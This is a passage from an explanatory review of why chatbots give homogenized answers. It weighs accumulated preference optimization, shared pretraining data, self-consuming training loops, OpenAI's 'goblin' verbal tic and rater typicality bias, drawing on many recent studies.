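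*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy based on their analysis. They adjusted the rewards so that the ideal model would give every sufficiently good answer the same probability, and the trained models' answers became more varied without getting worse. This is decent evidence that the objective causes much of the narrowing, at least in their experiments.

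Their argument weakens the accumulated view in one respect, because if the target of a single round at β = 0.001 is already one answer, a long history of rounds isn't needed to explain homogenization. But chatbots still give varied answers to many questions, so either training stops well short of its target or the rewards for those answers are almost equal. If training stops short, more rounds matter because each one gives it more time to approach the same answer.

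### What a new model inherits

A new pretraining run starts from fresh weights, so the new model doesn't inherit the preferences that earlier training stored in the old weights. If developers trained every model this way and carried nothing else over, the effects of optimization would accumulate within one model's training but not across generations.

In practice, a good deal carries over from one model generation to the next. Some releases continue from an old checkpoint, as DeepSeek V3.2 did. Developers reuse old models' answers as fine-tuning examples, and older models often write or rank the answers in preference data. Web text used for pretraining also now includes a lot of chatbot writing.

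Optimization can accumulate through selected outputs alone, even if every model starts from fresh weights. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of the image generator Midjourney. It offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In their analysis, if each new model learns only from such picks and users choose among very many candidates, t generations have the same effect as RLHF with β set to 1/t. This requires no reward model or inherited weights, because users' preferences shape the training data again in each generation.

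Fresh human data limits the effect. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a version in which users' tastes also drift toward what the model shows them. An answer that starts with enough of an advantage takes over completely if the model trains only on selected outputs, but adding enough reference data in every round makes the system settle at one stable mixture wherever it started. In the river example, if half of each generation's training data stayed at the original 60/40 split and users chose among very many candidates, the river's share would level off at about 69 percent and never reach 97.

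Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, directly tested how models inherit traits from their predecessors. They gave small and medium-sized open models an exaggerated trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they called "bliss", and then trained a chain of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A chain counted as amplifying the trait if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

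When every cycle restarted from the original model, so that only the text passed forward, the trait usually faded or held steady. In training on free-form documents, it grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification was just as fragile in training on chat answers. One chain that began with 24 seed examples amplified the trait, but with two more examples the trait faded almost to nothing. With enough data, though, the trait survived at least 20 cycles without getting stronger.

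DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The trait reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, in some runs to an extreme, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. In a forum summary, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, the team calls such restarts the cleanest defense they have evidence for, but probably unrealistic, since developers would lose their cumulative improvements.

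These experiments fit the theory quite well. The chains that restarted with plain imitation had no judge choosing among the outputs, so there was no selection pressure to compound. They show that a habit can last through many generations of copied text, but don't test whether selected text would strengthen it. The DPO result is also less surprising than it looks because, according to the summary, the setup basically rewards the model for moving ever further from the original. The seeded traits were much more extreme than anything a developer would train in on purpose.

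As the trait grew under DPO, the models' wording at first became less predictable. They expressed superstition in more varied ways before the most extreme runs degenerated into short, repetitive text. This complicates the link to homogenization, because a trait can accumulate, at least for a while, without the answers becoming less varied.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a habit building up in commercial chatbots. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at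 the time.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in the optional "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, which nobody had intended. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

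OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Reward made the creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs were used for supervised fine-tuning, and that training made the words more common again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too.

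OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes. It forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

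This case fits most of what the accumulated view predicts. A small reward that nobody noticed affected behavior well outside its intended setting, and the habit outlived that setting. The habit is also an example of displacement, since people rarely use goblins to explain software. The last link is the weakest, because OpenAI found the words in GPT-5.5's training data but reports no comparison run without those examples, so it's unclear how much of the increase they caused.

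The episode also shows how accumulation can end. Goblins are conspicuous, and once OpenAI's staff noticed them, they could find the reward that encouraged them and remove it. A preference for slightly more conventional metaphors would be much harder to spot, and people who noticed it might not think it needed fixing.

### Training on earlier models' text

An older worry about training on model outputs is that it can reduce variety regardless of anyone's preferences. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's text, the models lose the rarer parts of the original data. Sampling alone can cause this loss. If a metaphor makes up 1 percent of a model's answers and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the metaphor, and a later model can't recover it from the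 text.

Such losses are random, so companies running separate loops would lose different rare answers. But they would all tend to keep the common ones, so the loops could still make models more alike.

Later work found that the outcome depends on the mix of data. Ferbach and colleagues describe an earlier proof that the loop stays stable if model outputs make up less than a third of the training data. They extended the proof to larger shares, provided the model fits the real data closely enough. When people select the outputs, retraining no longer preserves the original distribution, but a steady supply of real data still limits how far the model can drift. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the training data among a growing number of models and concluded that more distinct models reduce collapse.

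The supply of model-written text is large. Graphite, a company with a commercial interest in AI search, estimates that as many AI-written as human-written articles now appear online. It also ran 1,528 simulations in which chatbots with web search retrieved articles made from their own earlier answers, and the answers collapsed. That loop involves no training, so it would work even with fresh weights. But as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out, a simulation doesn't prove that real AI search is collapsing. Developers also filter their training data and mix it with human writing, so earlier models influence new ones less through web text than through the fine-tuning data a company picks from its own models' outputs.

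### Optimizing past the point of benefit

Repeatedly optimizing a chatbot against an imperfect reward model can also make its answers worse. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a chatbot against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then leveled off or fell, a decline researchers call overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in methods like DPO.

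Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A logarithm grows very slowly, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the safe distance. A developer who sets a fresh allowance for each round, measured from the latest model, could go well past the limit without exceeding the allowance in any one round.

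But repeated training can also correct mistakes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model over four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on its latest outputs and retraining the reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the preference data from all earlier rounds, though a little remained after the last. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned chatbot was robust, while runs that continued from the previous round's chatbot often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

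Errors in the reward don't have to accumulate if someone keeps checking them against fresh judgments, but those checks don't prevent narrowing. If people really like the river slightly more than the thief, a perfectly accurate reward model scores the river slightly higher, and six rounds still take it from 60 to 97 percent. New judgments would confirm the preference each time. A developer could therefore fix overoptimization completely and still end up with a chatbot that says the same thing to everyone.

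### Why different companies would end up alike

Accumulation explains how one model can become repetitive, but not why competitors' models would become repetitive in the same way. Companies have different raters, guidelines and products. If their rewards differ, the compounding that exaggerates small preferences should also exaggerate the differences between companies. The Nerdy reward, for example, was part of OpenAI's own personality feature, and by itself it would have made ChatGPT less like its rivals.

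In the river example, suppose two companies start from the same 60/40 split, but one company's judges slightly favor the river and the other's favor the thief by the same margin. After six rounds, the first chatbot uses the river 97 percent of the time and the second uses it 7 percent of the time. Each becomes very repetitive, but the chance that they give the same answer falls from 52 percent to 10 percent. Accumulated optimization alone therefore predicts more repetition within each model, but not whether different models will become more alike.

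The usual reply is that the companies' rewards may be alike, perhaps because human raters everywhere tend to favor typical text. The rewards only need to be alike enough that the companies' judges rank the same answer first, however slightly. If one company's reward gap is half of β and another's is a tenth of β, six rounds raise the probability of the river to 97 percent at the first and 73 percent at the second, and further rounds bring the second close to certainty too.

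A shared starting point could also help different companies' models converge. In the model of Wei and colleagues, any answer can become the permanent winner when training uses only selected outputs, and the initial advantage determines which one does. Two companies whose base models already favored the river could both lock onto it as users got used to what they were shown, while companies with different starting points could lock onto different answers. If a shared starting point explains the convergence, the shared data would determine the answer and accumulation would only make it dominant.

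Companies might also borrow from one another's models. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models a group of trainers with separate rewards, and in some versions each trainer uses a blend of its neighbors' models as its reference. One company's changes to its model then become part of the others' starting point, and the models can stay similar even though the rewards differ.

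All three replies add something to the theory beyond repeated optimization. The claim that rewards are alike is also hard to check, because commercial developers keep their reward models private. Inferring it from the similarity of the chatbots would be circular, so supporting it requires evidence about the judges.

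## The case for shared data

The shared-data view is that different companies' base models already favor the same answers because they learned from largely the same public text, and that assistant training only makes those preferences visible. On this view, two chatbots both say "oak" when asked to name a tree because they learned about trees from the same web pages. This would explain the similarity even if the judges each company uses to rate answers have different tastes.

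Open models are trained on a lot of the same text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, remains a popular source, according to *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes the training of a small open model. Its developers compared two public collections filtered from web crawls, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which together hold 5.1 trillion tokens. Commercial developers don't publish enough detail for outsiders to measure the overlap between their data, so the best evidence comes from open models, where researchers can check which styles and views a base model favors before it is trained as an assistant.

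### Metaphors that fine-tuning didn't teach

Fortier and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from two sizes of OLMo 3 and two sizes of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference optimization, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was already 0.71 to 0.81. In the finished models it was 0.81 to 0.84, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers.

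Fine-tuning itself could have caused the similarity, so this doesn't yet favor shared data. Other models wrote many of the example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3, which may have copied their habits. Fortier and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B themselves, with a dataset small enough to control. They took 950 examples from LIMA, a public set that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors in the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 covered the topics they planned to test or used images that might influence the results.

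They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its answers about hope varied more, with a compass only slightly more common than other images. On average, the top image for a topic appeared in 39 percent of the answers. A second format, which put the image before the topic, produced similar images, but the answers were less concentrated.

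The fine-tuning data never linked these topics to these images, so the preferences probably came from pretraining. But Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, so they may have taught the model to write like a chatbot as well as to follow the format.

In the next experiment, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor about each topic to the training data. When they added the image that the model already used most often, the average share of answers containing it rose from 39 to 69 percent, and ranged from 48 to 92 percent depending on the topic. When they added the model's sixth most common image, such as a thief for time, it appeared in only 1 to 12 percent of answers. The model didn't learn to use food images such as "time is a sandwich" at all, and the river still appeared in 48 percent of its answers about time. The results were much the same when the researchers retrained all of the model's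 weights instead of a small add-on.

Fine-tuning can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify one. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data repeated it five to seven times. The metaphor was hard to instill, since a single copy failed even though training went over each example about 14 times. But a commercial fine-tuning set can contain millions of examples, and a phrase that the model writing them tends to use could easily recur more than seven times. The goblins in ChatGPT also show that a reward can establish an image that people rarely use.

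### What base models already favor

If the favorites come from pretraining, base models should have them too. Fortier and colleagues had three base models continue the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The answers varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, to imitate the start of a chatbot's reply, the answers became much more alike. The table lists the most common image for each topic with that opening, alongside the favorites of the Llama model that had learned only the metaphor format.

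| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | OLMo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1 after format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |

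The base models can be repetitive without any assistant training, but they don't always repeat the same image. All three used the same image for doubt and language and related images for hope, but they differed on time and nostalgia. After Llama was fine-tuned on the format, its top image stayed the same for only two of the five topics. OLMo's base model strongly favored comparing time to a thief, yet sample answers from the tuned OLMo 3 models compare it to a river, as most chatbots do. Assistant training therefore does more than expose a ranking of images already fixed in the base model.

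Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several sets of preferences and that the context determines which one appears. They found support for this by showing Llama three example metaphors before the one it had to complete. When the examples used well-known comparisons, such as a rollercoaster or a storm, Llama called time a river in 82 percent of its answers. When the examples were less conventional, such as a library or a kettle, that share fell to 27 percent, and no other image came close to replacing the river. Examples about nature led to more metaphors involving mist, seeds and fog.

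Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern when models made random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number. They tested successive training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 tasks, collecting 2,000 answers to each of 100 lead-ins. The base models' answers varied with the lead-in, but after supervised fine-tuning all 100 lead-ins gave nearly the same distribution of answers. That distribution was close to one the base model had already produced with a particular lead-in, which they call the seed. They compare the change to a liquid crystallizing around a seed crystal.

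To measure this, they divided the largest distance between the seed and any of the 100 distributions after fine-tuning by the largest such distance before it. The ratio dropped sharply at fine-tuning. Later training moved the model slightly away from the seed's exact shape but put more probability on the seed's main peaks. The probability on those peaks ended up about 43 percent higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28 percent higher for Tülu 3.

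For a given task, Samanta and colleagues could find a lead-in that made OLMo 2's base model behave much like the fine-tuned Tülu 3, even though Tülu 3 was built on a base model from a different family. This fits the idea that shared data gives base models a similar range of behavior.

But the method picks the seed after the fact by choosing the closest match among 100 varied candidates, and at least one of that many will often be fairly close. It shows that the tuned behavior was within the base model's range, but not why training settled on it rather than one of the other 99. Samanta and colleagues list predicting the seed in advance as an open problem. They also couldn't find a seed for random color names or one-word metaphors about time, which are closer to what people ask chatbots for.

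Parikh tested base models on a much wider range of answers. For each of the 96 categories in the One-Word Census, Parikh took the chatbots' most common answers, about six per category, and measured the probability a base model assigned to each. This avoids the problem that base models often don't answer questions. Among the listed answers, the base models gave the chatbots' modal answer the highest probability in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. For the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 percent both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the modal answer's share of the listed answers' total probability rose from 44 to 58 percent.

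The ranking stayed largely intact while the top answer moved further ahead, which is what sharpening looks like. This result is the strongest evidence that shared data influences which answers chatbots favor, because it covers many topics and doesn't depend on a friendly opening line. However, the list contained only answers that chatbots already give, so a base model's true favorite might not be on it. In about a third of categories, even OLMo 3.1 ranked a different answer first, so its data can't explain the chatbots' choice as simply there.

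### Why word frequency isn't enough

The simplest explanation for these rankings, that models repeat the words they have seen most, fits the data poorly. Parikh compared the chatbots' answers with a large database of word frequencies. In only 14 of 96 categories was the modal answer also the one that is most common in text. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer's share would have averaged 12 percent instead of 63 percent.

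Word frequency matters a little. More frequent words tended to be given as answers more often in 82 of the 95 categories that Parikh could test, with an average correlation of 0.30. But frequency didn't determine which word was the top answer or how large its lead was. Fortier and colleagues likewise found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text couldn't predict which metaphors would converge.

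These results rule out only a crude version of the shared-data view. A language model predicts words in context, and most sentences containing "potato" are about cooking or farming, not about naming a vegetable. A fairer test would count how often writers offer a word as an example of its category, as in "vegetables such as carrots".

Psychologists call the most typical member of a category its prototype, and many of the winning answers look like prototypes. The gap in concentration between the models and the American students was widest in categories with one standard example, such as oak for trees. However, the models' most common answers often differed from the students', so a prototype in text may differ from the one in people's heads. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models on Italian categories. It compared the probabilities they gave to two sentences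 of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the example that came most readily to people and one with the example that came least readily. The models often picked out the typical example, but they did worse in categories where people had named many examples. Earlier studies had found only a moderate correlation between models' judgments of typicality and people's.

Models may also favor words that people learn as children. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people and models listed words beginning with a given letter. People produced a word more often if it was common (a correlation of 0.55) or if children learn it early (0.52 in magnitude), and both factors also helped predict the words that models produced. Oak, apple and carrot would all fit this pattern, though listing words by their first letter is a rather different task from naming a tree.

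Genre could explain the metaphors better than either of these explanations. A request to write a metaphor about time resembles a school exercise, and sample answers to such exercises often compare time to a river. The experiments with example metaphors support this, since Llama chose the conventional image when the examples were conventional and gave more varied answers when they weren't.

Assistant training may have a similar effect by selecting a kind of speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in tuned models' internal activity that corresponds to their assistant character, then pushed two base models in that direction as they generated text. The base models began to describe themselves the way helpful people do and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes much less. The assistant character therefore seems to come mainly from kinds of helpful people already present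 in the pretraining text. Such people usually explain things with the standard example, so if every company trains its model to sound like a patient teacher, the models will tend to give those standard examples too. This explanation depends on the companies choosing the same sort of speaker as well as on shared data.

None of these mechanisms easily explains "serendipity", the chatbots' favorite answer to "Pick a word". Among the 122 different answers, it ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text. The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced it in 199 usable answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples involved a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times.

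Parikh treats this as a correlation, because nobody has trained the model without those examples. Still, the word clearly arrived after pretraining. Preference optimization then cut its share to 7 percent, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2 percent, so the habit didn't accumulate steadily either.

### Whether models learn the same picture of the world

A more ambitious theory is that models would become alike even with different training data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that capable models develop increasingly similar internal representations because all their data comes from the same world. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes for an input, and two models represent things similarly if they place the same things close together. Huh and colleagues reasoned that few representations can support many tasks at once,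 so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger models should also be better at finding the best representation.

Their main test compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured the proportion of neighbors that the two lists shared. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the vision models, even though they had been trained only on text.

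Critics have since narrowed the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise just because models get bigger. Wider models score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the image and caption pairs and measured how high unrelated representations would score. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

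Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. When they searched 15 million images, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make. The proportion of neighbors the two models had in common fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. They also found that among recent language models, better ones no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that agreement does still increase as language models improve if the captions are clean and informative. But they too found much less agreement between language and vision models than between two models of the same kind.

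*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survived the correction compare different things from those that didn't, which makes it hard to say exactly what is converging.

The dispute is mostly about comparing text with images, and chatbots all learn from text. Koepke and colleagues found that models of the same kind still had similar neighbors in the larger collections, so two language models may well represent the world similarly. But this can't explain homogenization by itself. A model that represents oaks, maples and willows correctly still has to choose one. If it had learned human writing perfectly, it would choose each tree as often as human writers do in the same context, so its answers would be as varied as theirs. Similar representations might explain why chatbots' answers come from the same few trees, but not why 95 percent of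 them are "oak".

### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

The base models in these experiments all came out in 2024 or later, when the web already contained chatbot writing. If a base model favors the same answers as chatbots, it may have learned them from chatbots.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's archives to estimate how common AI-generated text is on the web. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before ChatGPT. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The share was 33 percent for pages entirely in English and 17 percent for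 pages with no English.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages. But the Pew team counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and reported the share that the detector flagged, without the same correction for errors. The estimate therefore depends a lot on what counts as AI-written and on how many such pages the detector misses. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, even the Pew figure was over a third.

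The web contained less AI text when developers trained the models that Fortier and colleagues studied. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, and Llama 3.1 came out that July, so most of what it learned from the web must have been written by people. But an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." could steer a base model toward the small part written by AI. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers, and suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-like text.

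Developers filter the web crawls they train on. Several popular filters may favor chatbot text, although filters could in principle remove it. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), DCLM's developers trained their filter with model-written instruction data as the good examples and ordinary web pages as the bad ones. FineWeb-Edu's developers trained theirs on a Llama 3 chatbot's ratings of how educational each page was. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another public collection, whose developers trained a filter on 200,000 good examples, 190,000 of them written by the chatbot Mixtral.

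Filters like these can influence a base model even if no chatbot text gets through. A page that someone wrote in 2010 is more likely to pass if it resembles a chatbot's answer or if a chatbot would rate it highly. Tuned models thus help determine which human writing the next base model learns from. Some developers also add model-written text on purpose. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes pretraining on equal amounts of web text and model-rewritten text, which improved performance.

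This makes the effects of data and optimization harder to separate. The invented chatbot described earlier compared time to a river in 60 percent of its answers before preference optimization and 97 percent after six rounds. If a quarter of the next base model's training text about time came from that chatbot, and the rest was human writing with the original 60 percent rate, the new base model would start at about 69 percent. That is almost as high as the 71 percent the original model reached after a full round of preference optimization. Researchers who tested the new base model might attribute its stronger preference for rivers to the data, although optimization of an earlier model had produced the increase.

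A base model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT, selected by a filter that no chatbot had helped to train, could separate the influence of human writing from that of earlier chatbots. If that model responded to Fortier and colleagues' 30 metaphors with the same images of rivers and shadows, human writing would be enough to explain the preference. If its images were much more varied, the newer base models probably picked up much of their narrowness from earlier chatbots.

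## The case for shared preferences, and the words chatbots overuse

Companies train their chatbots toward the answers that judges prefer. If judges everywhere have similar tastes, the companies will end up with similar chatbots without copying one another. Accumulated optimization can explain why competitors become alike only if judges' tastes agree to some extent.

Judges might like whatever is typical, which would reinforce answers that base models already favor, such as comparing time to a river. They might also like particular things that people seldom write, which could explain why chatbots overuse words like "delve". There is better evidence for the preference for typical answers, but that preference can't explain the overuse of uncommon words.

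### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, favoring familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. The idea comes from psychology findings that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly and to judge statements that are easy to process as truer. If raters have these tendencies when rating text, a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

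To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token under a base model. Then they estimated how strongly the difference in log-likelihood predicted which answer the raters had found more helpful. The weight, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A weight of zero would mean no bias.

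An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59 percent of the time. The estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

Correctness is only one part of quality, though. A clear, well-organized answer is probably both easier to predict and more helpful, so some of α may reflect a preference for clarity. The analysis didn't adjust for length either. Longer answers give the base model more context, which tends to make each token easier to predict, and judges often prefer longer answers. The true bias could therefore be much smaller than the estimate.

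In a broader check, researchers compared five base models with the judgments in four widely used preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in roughly 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This held for datasets judged by humans and for UltraFeedback, which was judged by GPT-4. The researchers did not try to separate typicality from quality in this comparison.

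### How the bias picks the same winner everywhere

The effect on training follows from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, p*(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".) Suppose the reward for an answer is its real quality, u(y), plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

r(y) = u(y) + α log ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula gives

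p*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels out. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to a power above one, which is what sharpening means.

If α is twice β, the power is three, and the tree shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent become 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent. Two companies whose base models start near these shares will both move toward oak, even if their staff never meet and neither trains on the other's outputs. If a developer runs three such rounds, each starting from the last model, and the raters' sense of what is typical stays the same, the power rises to seven and oak's share to 88 percent.

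Shared raters can make companies' chatbots more alike even when their base models favor different answers. The formula uses the base model's probabilities as a stand-in for what raters find familiar, but people find oaks just as familiar whichever company's chatbot they are rating. Suppose a rival's base model answers maple 40 percent of the time and oak 30 percent, while familiarity among its raters still follows the original shares. With the same strength of bias, the rival's finished chatbot answers oak 52 percent of the time and maple 39 percent.

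Something like this may explain why OLMo 3's favorite metaphor for time changed from a thief to a river during assistant training. Fine-tuning examples written by other models could also have caused the change, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

The estimates of α don't show how much sharpening happens in practice, because they use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.57, the power would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens. The bias could have a large effect on which tree a chatbot names and almost none on an essay, unless the penalty is very weak or the effect adds up over many rounds.

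### Asking for several answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. A chatbot asked five times for one joke about coffee may tell the same pun about getting "mugged" each time. They instead ask it for five jokes and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that the most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely list contains several different jokes.

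The variety score is 100 minus the average embedding similarity in percent. Averaged over the tested models, the method raised the score from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. An AI judge's quality scores for the poems hardly changed. Large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as small ones.

People also noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of answers as follows:

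| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made the larger difference.

The alternatives are evidently still in the model after training, since *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompting method recovered about two-thirds of a base model's variety. But this result does little to show whether raters caused the collapse, because the same prompt should also help if fine-tuning or shared data had made one joke dominant.

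Later work found a similar gap between what tuned models can describe and what they do. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to pick among options that should be equally likely gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. In some cases the top option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, a difference too large for any available temperature setting to overcome. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

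### Who the judges are

Outsiders can't check how similar companies' judges are, because most preference data is private. There is some overlap among open models. OLMo 3's post-training data, for example, includes material from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's preferences may have influenced a model from a different developer. Companies also often recruit human raters from the same parts of the world, mainly lower-income countries where English is widely used.

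AI judges could be a stronger common influence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that AI judges score predictable text higher than people do, prefer typical AI style to less predictable human stories, and favor answers from related models. This could create a loop in which training narrows a model's writing and the same model, used as a judge, rewards narrow writing.

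Nik Khah and Bahreini tested part of that loop on two open families of small models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write very short stories and judge stories by the other family. As expected, the writing became more predictable. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2's stories were 9 percent less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 25 percent less, as measured by the other family's base model.

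When asked which of two stories was better, the trained judges favored the more predictable one hardly more than their base models did. The estimated increase was less than one percentage point for every judge. With only ten writing prompts, the experiment can't exclude an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. An increase of that size could still matter if it compounded over many rounds.

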